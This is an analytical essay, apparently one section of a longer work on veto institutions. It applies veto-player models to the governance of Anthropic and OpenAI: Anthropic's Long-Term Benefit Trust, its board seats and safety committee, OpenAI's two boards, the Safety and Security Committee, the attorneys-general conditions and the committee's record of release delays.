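Three of the six restrictive institutions lost their veto, and neither of the two less restrictive ones did. The congruence scores fit the argument less well. Belgium's Senate had the highest score and still lost its veto, while Sweden's upper house scored slightly higher than Japan's, which kept its veto. Only Finland, with a restrictive veto and consistently low congruence, matches the argument without further explanation.

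Ganghof and Eppner therefore turn to the history of each case. Sweden's average does not show that the Social Democrats were over-represented in the upper house, which made it harder for their opponents to form a government. The other parties wanted to abolish the upper house, and the Social Democrats agreed only after losing ground in elections and as part of a deal that also changed the electoral system. Belgium reformed its Senate as part of a move to federalism. Ganghof and Eppner suggest that politicians may have reduced the Senate's powers because they expected it to become less congruent, but they call this speculative. Their explanations are plausible, but with eight cases and so much room for interpretation, they are open to the objection Ganghof raised against veto-player studies in 2003.

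Changes within countries provide somewhat better support. In Japan, pressure for reform grew as the two chambers' majorities diverged and eased when they became similar again. In Italy, growing differences between the chambers made it harder to form governments and keep them in office, and Matteo Renzi's government tried to weaken the Senate. The government could not do this alone, and the Senate kept its powers when voters rejected the plan in a 2016 referendum. *Bicameralism and Policy Responsiveness to Public Opinion* (Ezrow 2023) cites a survey in which more than 60% of voters said they had decided on the content of the reform, and fewer than 15% said they had used their vote to reward or punish the government. This suggests that some observers were wrong to take the result as a protest against Renzi.

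A body can also protect its veto by seldom using it. Many observers believe that such restraint has helped the Canadian Senate keep an absolute veto over legislation. Such a body can still block an exceptional measure, but its formal power is a poor guide to how it acts in ordinary years.

Finland and Germany suggest another way for a veto to last. Their veto institutions had similarly low congruence but worked differently. A third of Finland's parliament could delay a law until after the next election, so a government with an ordinary majority often needed the opposition's consent. Germany's Bundesrat decides by majority, its composition changes often, and national party leaders cannot fully control its members, so a federal government has more chances to find the votes it needs. Even so, in 2006 German politicians changed the federal system partly to reduce the share of laws that the Bundesrat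 could block.

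## Anthropic's board, trust and safety committee

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that might restrain the company's board but also elects most of its members. Five trustees run the Trust, and two of the directors it elected make up the board's safety and risk committee. Whether the board, the Trust and the committee can disagree with one another depends on how their members are appointed and removed. German constitutional judges, for example, can disagree with a government because other parties helped choose them and because they keep their seats for 12 years.

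Many of these details became public only when Anthropic prepared to list its shares. The company filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that it had priced the shares at $83 each. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that trading began the next day and valued the company at about $2 trillion. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, an amended prospectus kept the October filing's division of power between the founders and the trust.

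### Who elects the directors

Anthropic has five classes of shares. The trust holds the only Class T share, which carries no right to profits but lets the trust elect and remove certain directors. Founder LLC, a company owned by seven of Anthropic's founders, holds the only Class F share. This share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, however many ordinary shares Anthropic issues (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Google and Amazon hold Class N shares, which have no general vote, and employees hold Class E shares, which carry votes only on special matters.

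The board has seven seats. According to La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the trust alone elects three directors. Stockholders elect another three, and the founders' 50.1% lets them fill those seats alone. The trust nominates the seventh director, but the board's nominating committee must consent to the appointment and to any removal. Anthropic expects the founders to control that committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, a founder and Anthropic's president and board chair, sits on the committee.

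Other accounts give the trust four seats. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* does so based on a September draft of the prospectus, as does Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article. The two counts agree if the fourth seat is the one that needs the committee's consent. The table compares the prospectus with the board as of 7 October, as reconstructed from the company's charter in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

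| Seats | Before the offering | Under the prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The trust elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan | The trust elects |
| 1 | The trust's seat, vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026 | The trust nominates and the nominating committee must consent |
| 2 | Common stockholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei | Stockholders elect, with 50.1% of the vote in the founders' hands |
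| 1 | Preferred stockholders elected Yasmin Razavi | Stockholders elect, with 50.1% of the vote in the founders' hands |

To use their majority, at least four of the seven founders must agree on how to cast the Class F share, since each has one vote in Founder LLC, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If fewer than four agree, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A holders. A founder can lose membership in the LLC by leaving Anthropic or selling too many shares, and the other members can remove a founder for cause. Once two or fewer founders or their successors remain, the Class F share begins to lose its power.

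The balance between the founders and the trust is therefore likely to change. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi expects the founders to run the company for a long time and the trust to run it once enough of them have left. Even if the trust restrains very little under the present founders, it could matter a great deal under their successors.

### The seventh seat

If the trust's three directors want a stricter policy than the three directors the founders elect, and the seventh director's position is between theirs, she is the board's median member. The nominating committee's consent covers only her seat out of the seven, but her vote may decide the outcome.

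Suppose the safety policy is again at 8 on the strictness scale. Management, which drafts the changes, wants 4, as do the founders' three directors. Three of the trust's directors want 7. Loosening the policy takes four votes, so management has to win over the seventh director, whom the trust also elects or nominates. If she wants 7, she rejects anything below 6, and management has to settle for 6. If she wants 6.5, she accepts 5, and if she wants 6 or lower, she accepts 4. The trust's majority therefore restrains management only if its fourth director wants a policy stricter than 6.

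An empty seat could help management as much as a sympathetic director would. Under the charter that loops describes, the chief executive breaks ties on the board, provided that he is a director and has no conflict of interest. With the seventh seat empty, the example's votes split three to three, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would decide. If that rule survived the offering, a nominating committee that cared only about this policy would accept a nominee at 6 or below and refuse anyone stricter, because the vacancy would already give management 4. The committee would have other reasons to fill the seat, including the work a director does and how a long vacancy would look to investors.

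All four of the trust's directors served together for less than seven weeks, from 14 April 2026, when Narasimhan joined the board, until Kreps resigned in May. Kreps's seat had been vacant for more than four months when loops wrote in October.

For certain matters, listed in an unpublished agreement, earlier versions of the charter required approval from either 61% of the directors or the director elected by preferred stockholders. On a full board, 61% means five votes, so the trust's four directors could not have approved these matters on their own. The charter that loops describes no longer contains this rule, but a separate agreement with investors may still give the preferred stockholders' director special powers.

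The consent requirement could also protect a director who turns out stricter than the founders expected. The founders cannot remove her through their shareholder vote, and the trust cannot remove her without the committee's consent. Like a German constitutional judge, she could keep her seat while disagreeing with either side. The trust can remove its other three directors at will.

These examples assume that each group of directors votes as a bloc, but real directors may not. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, all seven must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated public purpose. A director the founders elect could decide that this duty calls for a stricter policy. But the law doesn't prescribe the balance, so directors with the same duty can also reach the conclusions their electors hoped for.

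### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, and each serves a one-year term. A trustee who wants another term therefore needs the support of the other trustees rather than management. However, loops notes that the trust agreement is not public and may contain further rules about selection.

A self-renewing body can preserve the outlook of the people who first chose it, but most of the original trustees have left. The original five were Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah, Paul Christiano and Zach Robinson. Matheny left in December 2023, and Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems follow human intentions, left in April 2024. Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist, joined in 2025. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the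 Supreme Court of California, had become a trustee.

Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, was also a trustee by the autumn. CNA reported that the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined on 21 October 2026. These four and Shah, who chairs the trust, would fill all five places. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, connects the appointment with the pressure a stock market listing would put on Anthropic's unusual structure.

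According to the prospectus, the trust's arrangements are meant to minimise the trustees' exposure to Anthropic's financial performance, and the Class T share pays them nothing. Any fee they receive would give them a reason to stay in office, but it would not rise if a looser policy raised the share price. By contrast, each of the seven founders had between 241 million and 246 million Class A shares at the end of September, including some stock options, worth about $20 billion at the offering price. The founders have pledged 80% of their holdings to charity, which would leave each with about $4 billion.

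The trustees' careers also give them some distance from the company. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told La Nación that people in Silicon Valley can become convinced that their work is good for humanity and fail to ask the right questions about it. A central banker, a judge and a physicist are less likely to have absorbed that view at work. But they may find it harder to judge technical claims about AI models without help, and much of that help comes from Anthropic.

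In April 2026 Anthropic formally required regular briefings for the trust. The charter also entitles the trust to advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. These measures make it harder for management to surprise the trustees, but they do not give the trustees a second source of facts, so having no financial stake does little to protect them from a mistake in a briefing.

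### Who can overrule the trust

The trust's influence also depends on how easily others can change or abolish it. The structure Anthropic described in 2023 allowed sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* focuses its criticism on this provision. It argues that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the terms, so outsiders had no evidence that the trust could do anything stockholders objected to.

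The charter alone is more reassuring. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock requires the trust's consent and supermajorities of several share classes, and loops found no clause that lets other stockholders override the trust. He infers that the means of dissolving the trust must be in the trust agreement. He also notes that the trust appears to be a party to an unpublished voting agreement, which could commit it to appoint directors in certain ways.

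These public descriptions have never made clear how large a majority could remove the trust. In June 2026, the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried said in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust and remove its directors, which he considered a useful restraint on trustees. The article gives no percentage. After the October filing, thezvi concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust, which would mean that the people best placed to remove it work for the company whose policy it might restrain.

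In the veto model, such a power could matter even if nobody used it. Suppose the policy is at 8, the trust wants 9 and holds a veto, and the founders and employees all want 5. The founders and employees could get 5 by dissolving the trust, but they would also face lawsuits and bad publicity, which they consider as harmful as a policy 1.5 points away from the one they want. They would therefore accept 6.5 rather than dissolve the trust. The trust knows that refusing would lead to 5, so it accepts 6.5 too. Its veto has kept the policy 1.5 points stricter than the founders and employees wanted, a gap equal to the harm they expected from dissolving the trust.

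Employees might refuse to help remove the trust. If their preferred policy is 7 in the same example, they would rather keep the existing policy of 8 than move to the policy of 5 that would follow the trust's removal. Since the founders cannot remove the trust without them, the employees' veto would protect the trust's veto. Anthropic distributes the employees' Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. That may give more weight to employees who care about the company's public purpose, although a generous donor can still believe that Anthropic should move faster. Class E also expires when the founders' special share does.

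The trust agreement allows the company, and groups of stockholders who have owned a large enough stake for long enough, to enforce the trust's terms, which is different from a right to abolish the trust. They might use that right to make careless trustees do their duty, or to threaten a lawsuit against trustees who imposed an expensive safety policy. Without the agreement's text, no one can show which use is more likely.

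### The safety and risk committee

The safety and risk committee has two members, Narasimhan and Liddell. The trust elected both as directors and can remove them. So neither member comes from the board's founders, and the committee is unlike one that a board's majority has filled with people close to it.

If the board needed the committee's approval to loosen the safety policy, either of the committee's two members could block the change, because a majority of two requires both votes. But knowing who the members are does not show that Anthropic needs the committee's approval.

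The committee's connection with the trust also affects how much separate protection it could give. Suppose the board prefers 5, and the trust has elected two committee members who share its preference for 7. If the existing policy is 8, the lowest policy the board would accept is 2. Also requiring approval from either the trust or the committee raises the lowest acceptable policy to 6, and requiring approval from both leaves it at 6. The second approval could become useful if the trustees later came to prefer 5 while the committee still preferred 7, but the trust could then replace the committee's members.

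Narasimhan led the drug company Novartis, and Liddell has been a chief financial officer at large companies and a White House official. Narasimhan's experience of drug approval could make him demanding about evidence, and Liddell's finance career could help him find weak internal controls. But neither director made his career in AI research, so the committee would need staff or outside experts who could test management's account of a model.

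### Vetoes and consultation in the safety policy

Anthropic calls its safety policy the Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from September 2023, required the board to approve changes after consulting the trust, which gave the board a veto over any loosening of the policy. Anthropic (2023) has since recorded several new powers for the trust in its public log, but no veto over amendments to the policy itself. If the original rule still applies, a trust that opposes a loosening has to persuade the board or change who sits on it.

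Changing the members would be slow and might fail. The trust can remove three directors on its own, one short of a majority of the board, and the nominating committee could protect the seventh. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told La Nación that the trust may be unable to remove a majority of directors and cannot determine everyday decisions. The prospectus states that the trust has no authority over daily management and strategy. The trust also cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes.

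The trust does have vetoes over some narrower decisions. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, introduced Risk Reports, in which Anthropic estimates the risks from all its deployed models. Both the board and the trust must approve a report that relies partly on marginal risk, which is the risk that Anthropic's models add to the existing risk from other companies' models. Version 3.2, from April, lets the trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers Anthropic selects.

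| Decision | Board's role | Trust's role |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the policy, under the 2023 rule | Must approve | Must be consulted |
| Issuing a Risk Report that relies partly on marginal risk | Must approve | Must approve |
| Starting an external review of a Risk Report | None specified in the log | May request one |
| Selecting the external reviewers | None specified in the log | Must approve Anthropic's selection |

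Approving marginal-risk reports is the clearest case in which one body could block what the other accepts. If rivals already sell a model with a dangerous ability, management can argue that another such model will add little harm, and commercial pressure makes this argument attractive. But each company could make the same argument about the others, and together they might create a danger that none would have accepted alone. A trust with no stake in Anthropic's sales has less reason than management to accept the argument too easily.

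Management might still be able to avoid this veto by how it writes a report. The rule on marginal risk does not apply if the report concludes that the total risk is low without comparing Anthropic with its rivals. In France, the parliamentary majority bypassed François Mitterrand's refusal to sign ordinances in a similar way. The effect of the trust's approval therefore depends partly on who decides whether a report relies on marginal risk.

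The power over outside reviewers could help with that problem, because reviewers can question both the estimate of total risk and the evidence behind it. They could also give the trust information that did not come from management's briefing. But Anthropic selects the reviewers, so the company has the proposer's advantage. The trustees would have more control over what they learn if they had the right to choose the reviewer and a budget to pay for the work.

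Some changes that loosen a safety policy may attract little attention because they look technical. In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy extended the interval between model evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic had completed its latest evaluations three days late, and explained that a longer interval would avoid rushed, poor-quality tests. In May 2025, version 2.2 changed a footnote about which attackers the company's security standard had to keep from stealing its models. The earlier footnote excluded only highly sophisticated insiders who worked for a state. The new one excluded sophisticated insiders in general, as well as state-compromised insiders. Anthropic described the revision as minor.

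Both changes made the policy less demanding in at least one respect. A careful trustee could still have supported either one, because the longer interval may have improved the tests and security against the excluded insiders may have been unrealistic. If the trust had to approve every loosening, someone would still need to decide which revisions count as loosening. If management made that decision, it could avoid the trust's veto by classifying a change as a clarification.

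### The removal of the pause commitment

Earlier versions of the policy implied that Anthropic would pause if a model became dangerously capable before adequate safeguards were ready. Version 3.0 removed that commitment. The company argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe if less careful developers continued and set the pace. This is a collective-action argument, because each company might prefer that all of them slow down but still have a reason not to slow down alone.

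In April, version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remained free to pause development whenever it considered a pause appropriate. This freedom gives an approving body much less power than a duty to pause would. If the policy required a pause when safeguards were missing, anyone who wanted to continue would have to change the policy, and a trust that could veto changes could keep the pause in place. When pausing is optional, development continues unless somebody with authority decides to stop it, so a veto over policy changes could not produce a pause.

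Under the 2023 rule, the board was to decide after consulting the trust. Anthropic's log dates the rewrite and links to the company's reasons, but it records no vote by directors or trustees and no dissent. Narasimhan did not join the board until April. If the other directors whom loops lists were in office when the new version took effect, three came from the trust and three from the stockholders, so the trust's directors lacked a majority. They could have prevented a majority against them by voting together, though under the charter's later rule the chief executive would have decided a tie.

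The absence of public dissent fits four explanations that would look much the same from outside. The trustees may have approved because they had come to share management's assumptions, in which case their separate judgement added little. They may have examined the collective-action argument independently and found it convincing. They may have objected privately during the consultation, or persuaded Anthropic to change the proposal before the final version.

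The absence of public dissent reveals little about what the trustees thought. Suppose an observer considers three possibilities equally likely at first: the trustees adopted management's view, agreed with it after an independent examination, or objected. The observer expects no public dissent 95% of the time if they agreed for either reason, and 80% of the time if they objected, because trustees may prefer to argue in private. After seeing no dissent, the observer should assign about 35% to each kind of agreement and 30% to an objection. These numbers are illustrative, but whenever both kinds of agreement make silence equally likely, silence doesn't help the observer tell them apart.

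Commercial interest makes the case harder to interpret. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic intends to use AI to improve its own AI systems and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Such a company gains from a policy that lets it keep up, whether or not the collective-action argument is sound. Yet Dario Amodei has urged the whole industry to slow down. Moran reports that he argued in a September 2026 essay that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger. His position is consistent with a sincere belief that slowing down works only if others do it too.

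The trustees' agreement would be better evidence for the argument than management's, because the trustees do not profit from it directly. The value of their agreement still depends on where they got their estimates of how fast rivals would advance, how dangerous the rivals' models would be, and how much influence Anthropic would lose by waiting. If management supplied all of these estimates, the trustees contributed different goals but hardly any independent judgement of the facts. A separate analysis for the trust, or a record of changes the trustees requested, would reveal more than the final vote.

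### Which way the influence runs

The absorption rule takes the bodies' positions as given, but a trust that elects directors may have helped to determine them. Suppose the founders would have chosen a board that wanted 4, but the trust wants 7 and elects enough directors that the board also wants 7. Abolishing the trust's veto would then leave the policy unchanged, because the board would refuse the same proposals. But abolishing the trust's power to elect directors could eventually let the policy fall to 4.

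The same agreement could develop in the other direction. The trust might choose directors at 7 who come to regard 5 as reasonable after years of working with Anthropic's executives and reading the company's forecasts. If the trustees hear the same forecasts, they may also move to 5 and see no reason to replace anyone. The prospectus, as quoted by The Straits Times, praises a "low-ego, truth-seeking environment" in which capability and safety strengthen each other. That culture could help people correct mistakes, but it could also make it difficult for anyone inside to question the belief that capability serves safety.

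Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* defends the design as a way to make directors accountable for balancing stockholders' interests against the public benefit when a decision could have consequences far beyond the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by the company's outside lawyers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, presents the trust as a supplement to the public benefit corporation. The corporate form permits directors to consider more than profit, and the Class T share lets people with no stake in those profits choose some of the directors. This addresses a real weakness, since a duty to balance interests has less effect if investors elect all the directors.

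The trust has used that power to elect Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan, two of whom now oversee safety and risk. These appointments are the most visible evidence of its influence. The trust also advises Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risks and effects on society, according to CNA. The powers in version 3.2 may have been added because trustees asked for better information after the February rewrite, or because management offered it unprompted. Anthropic's log does not record who proposed them.

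Thezvi sees the trust as a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The directors it has chosen lend that criticism some support. Hastings co-founded and ran Netflix, and Liddell and Narasimhan have also held senior posts at large organisations. They may insist on honest reports and competent management without wanting a much stricter safety policy than Anthropic's founders do. Specialists in AI safety might see dangers that these directors miss, though a specialist who had worked closely with Anthropic's researchers could share more of the company's assumptions.

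According to the prospectus, Anthropic chose not to develop image and video generation so that it could use its computing power for research and safety priorities. It also restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful cybersecurity abilities. Both decisions gave up commercial opportunities, which suggests that management itself sometimes wants a strict policy, but they do not show that the trust caused it. If management and the trust both stand at 7, the trust has no present effect.

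A better test would be a decision on which the trust and management disagreed. The trust could refuse a marginal-risk report, reject a proposed reviewer, or replace a director after Anthropic loosened its safety policy against the trust's wishes. An observer could then see whether Anthropic changed its plans, found another procedure, or tried to remove the trust. One refusal would show that the two disagreed, though not that the trust was right.

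## OpenAI's two boards and its safety committee

OpenAI has a safety committee that can halt a model's release, a broader power than any veto Anthropic's trust is known to hold. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that controls the company, OpenAI Group. The Foundation and the Group have separate boards, but the Group's nine directors also hold most of the seats on the Foundation's board.

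OpenAI began as a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. It took its present structure on 28 October 2025, when the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every Group director and can replace any of them at any time. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, noted in November 2025 that the Foundation's right to appoint directors is exclusive but its right to remove them is not. Someone else may therefore be able to dismiss a Group director, but only the Foundation can choose the replacement.

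### Members of the three bodies

Not For Private Gain (2026) listed ten Foundation directors at the start of September, and Paul Christiano became the eleventh on 9 September. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he had joined both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer at the Group. Zico Kolter holds the same position there.

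| Director | Foundation board | Group board | Safety and Security Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Chair | Chair | No |
| Sam Altman (chief executive) | Member | Member | No |
| Adam D'Angelo | Member | Member | Member |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Member | Member | No |
| Paul Nakasone | Member | Member | Member |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Member | Member | No |
| Nicole Seligman | Member | Member | Member |
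| David Vélez | Member | Member | No |
| Robin Vince | Member | Member | No |
| Zico Kolter | Member | Observer | Chair |
| Paul Christiano | Member | Observer | Member |

The committee column adds Christiano to the four members Peters named in The Verge in September 2024. The committee still had four members in November 2025, according to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025). If the three members other than the professor are still the same people, the nine shared directors hold all the votes at the Group, nine of the eleven at the Foundation and three of the five on the committee.

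OpenAI says the overlap lets its mission and its commercial success advance together and avoids "fragmented governance". Critics consider some fragmentation desirable. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026), Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation argues that such close ties between the boards do not suggest independent decisions. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* adds that the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman. In July 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced two new directors, Vélez and Vince, who each joined both boards at once.

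The committee has become more separate from management. OpenAI created it in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, and its members included Altman, the chief executive (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI still listed Altman and Taylor as members when Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, joined. By September 2024 Altman and Taylor had left the committee, and it had gained the authority, along with the full board, to delay a release, which is close to a veto.

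### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI first planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, reviewed the plan because both supervise charities. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity. OpenAI changed the plan, and both offices agreed not to object to the new one on certain conditions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists Delaware's conditions, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains California's.

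Both agreements keep the committee at the Foundation and bar its chair from the Group's board. Kolter, the chair, can attend all meetings of that board and its committees, and he receives the information its directors regularly get and anything else they receive about safety. When the Group's directors deal with safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most work as well as people can) benefits all of humanity.

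The committee can also require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a release, even when the model meets the company's own thresholds. This power partly makes up for the lack of a known veto over OpenAI's written safety policy. Suppose the Group loosens its release standard from 8 to 5 on the strictness scale, and the committee wants 7. The committee can still stop a model that meets 5 but falls short of 7. However, it must act one model at a time and know enough about each model to see that it falls short.

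California's memorandum also provides for a contract between the Foundation and the Group that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published that contract or explained which actions it covers. Not For Private Gain wants to know, for example, whether the committee reviewed the company's Pentagon contract. If management decides what counts as a safety matter, it can keep a decision from the committee by treating it as commercial.

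The two agreements differ slightly on membership. The Delaware agreement requires the Foundation to have at least two directors outside the Group's board within a year. Kolter and Christiano meet that requirement. The California agreement requires at least one "current" Foundation director, besides the committee's chair, to serve only at the Foundation. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, Christiano does not qualify, and one of the shared directors should have left the Group's board. OpenAI's description supports this reading, because it refers to a second director who will "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board.

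Taking a shared director off the Group's board would have changed the voting more than appointing Christiano did. With his appointment, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, or 82%, are also on the Group's board. If one of those nine had left the Group's board as well, the share would be eight of eleven, or 73%, which is still a large majority.

### Votes in the hands of the two observers

On the Foundation's board, Kolter and Christiano can block very little. The Group needs the Foundation's written approval for several major steps, such as changing its governance guidelines or selling material assets. Suppose both boards decide by simple majority, every director attends, and directors who sit on both boards vote the same way on each. A proposal that gets at least six of the nine votes on the Group's board then already has the six it needs at the Foundation. A proposal that passes by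 five to four has only five of the Foundation's eleven votes, so Kolter and Christiano can defeat it if they both vote against it.

The table shows that the two observers have a better chance on the committee. It counts how many shared directors would have to join them, assuming that a proposal needs a simple majority and fails on a tie.

| Body | Shared directors needed to pass a proposal | Shared directors needed to block one |
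|---|---|---|
| Foundation board, with Kolter alone | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Foundation board, with Kolter and Christiano | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Committee, with Kolter alone | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Committee, with Kolter and Christiano | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

When the committee had four members, its power depended on what happened if it did nothing. If a model needed the committee's approval for release, Kolter and one colleague could block it with a tied vote. If the model would be released unless the committee ordered a halt, Kolter needed two colleagues. With five members, stopping a release takes three votes in either case, so Kolter and Christiano need to persuade only one of D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. If both observers are stricter than those three, the committee's position is that of the strictest of the three.

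Christiano's views are unusually well documented. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. His general view of the risk suggests that he would be stricter than most of the board, but it doesn't settle how he would vote on a particular model.

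He also led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on making AI systems act as people intend, and he was one of the original trustees of Anthropic's trust. That experience should help him question technical claims, although he may share some assumptions with the researchers who make them.

### One director with two duties

When the same people sit on both boards, they bring the same preferences to each, so the absorption rule predicts that the second vote will change nothing. A director could still vote differently on the two boards if each board imposes a different legal duty, much as German judges and politicians disagree about taxes because they hold different offices.

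Suppose a shared director prefers a policy of 5 when she weighs safety against revenue and 7 when she considers only the mission, and the current policy is 8. At the Group she is allowed to weigh both, so she votes for 5. At the Foundation she must consider only the mission, and 5 is further from 7 than 8 is, so she should vote against the same change. If the other shared directors reason as she does, the Foundation's veto limits the loosening to 6, even though the same people hold most of the votes on both boards.

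This result depends on the two boards having different duties, but the attorneys general removed that difference for safety decisions. The Group's directors, like the Foundation's, must consider only the mission when making them, so a director who follows the rule will want 7 on both boards. The Group then chooses 7 itself, and the Foundation's vote changes nothing. If she ignores the rule and votes for 5 at the Group, the Foundation's vote would change the outcome only if she overruled her own decision there, which seems unlikely. The mission-only rule could therefore make the safety policy stricter, but through the Group's vote. The Foundation's separate duty matters more for decisions that OpenAI doesn't classify as safety or security.

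How much stricter the policy becomes depends on what directors think the mission requires. A director could believe that humanity benefits most if OpenAI builds powerful AI before its rivals, and that it needs revenue to do so. She would then give weight to commercial success even without considering stockholders' interests. Not For Private Gain observes that OpenAI sometimes describes its mission as building artificial general intelligence (AGI), although its formal mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it.

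Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each. The trainers are outside lawyers and the Group's chief compliance officer, who is an employee of the company these directors oversee. The training may still help directors remember to keep their two roles separate when they face a difficult vote, but it gives them no new reason to do so.

### Money, staff and information

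The Foundation has a large financial interest in the Group. When the restructuring closed, it held 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant that will give it more shares if the price increases more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain estimates that the Foundation's stake was worth about $190 billion after the Group raised money in March 2026. If delaying a release lowered the share price by 1% from that level, the Foundation would lose about $1.9 billion on paper. By contrast, Anthropic's trust holds a share that pays it nothing.

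Taylor has presented this link as an advantage, because the Foundation will have more to spend on charity if the company succeeds. But the argument also gives a conscientious director a charitable reason to favour an earlier release. The mission-only rule excludes stockholders' financial interests, and the Foundation is a stockholder, so a director who followed the rule strictly would ignore the Foundation's gain too.

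Of the ten directors who served before Christiano, six have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, according to Not For Private Gain. For example, Taylor's company builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and Vélez and Vince run banks that are OpenAI customers. All six are among the Group's nine voting directors, but only D'Angelo, whose company Quora is a major customer, is also on the committee. By this count, the committee has weaker financial reasons to approve a release than the full board does. The agreements require most of the Group's directors to be independent, but let the Group's board decide whether an outside interest compromises a director's independence.

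The committee's members have other jobs, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Kolter said in court that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to Lopatto and Field's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. The committee therefore probably depends on the company's staff for most of what it knows about a model. Christiano can judge their work as an expert, but his job advising the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation is unlikely to give him a separate source of facts, because he will recuse himself there from matters concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

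The Foundation could change this. The Group must provide, without charge, the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. But nine of that board's eleven members would be ruling on a claim against a company they also govern. Staff on loan from the Group might also bring the company's assumptions, so hiring people from elsewhere would do more to make the committee's judgement independent.

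### The delays that Kolter described

When OpenAI announced the restructuring, Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory". He saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. A few days later, O'Brien asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one. Kolter declined to answer because the committee's proceedings were confidential.

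Kolter did answer in May 2026, as a witness in *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had sued, claiming that its leaders had let the business overshadow its charitable mission. The jury sided with OpenAI, as KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports, and Musk said he would appeal. According to the trial transcript that Not For Private Gain cites, Kolter testified that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He also said that its requests for information before a final review had delayed models on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

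This testimony is the best evidence that the committee matters. Kolter gave it under oath and specified the number of formal requests. The company must have planned to release those models sooner, or there would have been nothing to delay, so the committee did more than ratify management's plans.

But a delay doesn't show that the committee and management wanted different things. The committee may have noticed a gap in the tests that management had missed, and management may have agreed once it heard about it. In that case the committee improved the decision as a like-minded second chamber can. The lack of pushback fits this explanation, but it would also fit a committee that requests only what it expects management to accept, or a management that objects but believes it has to comply.

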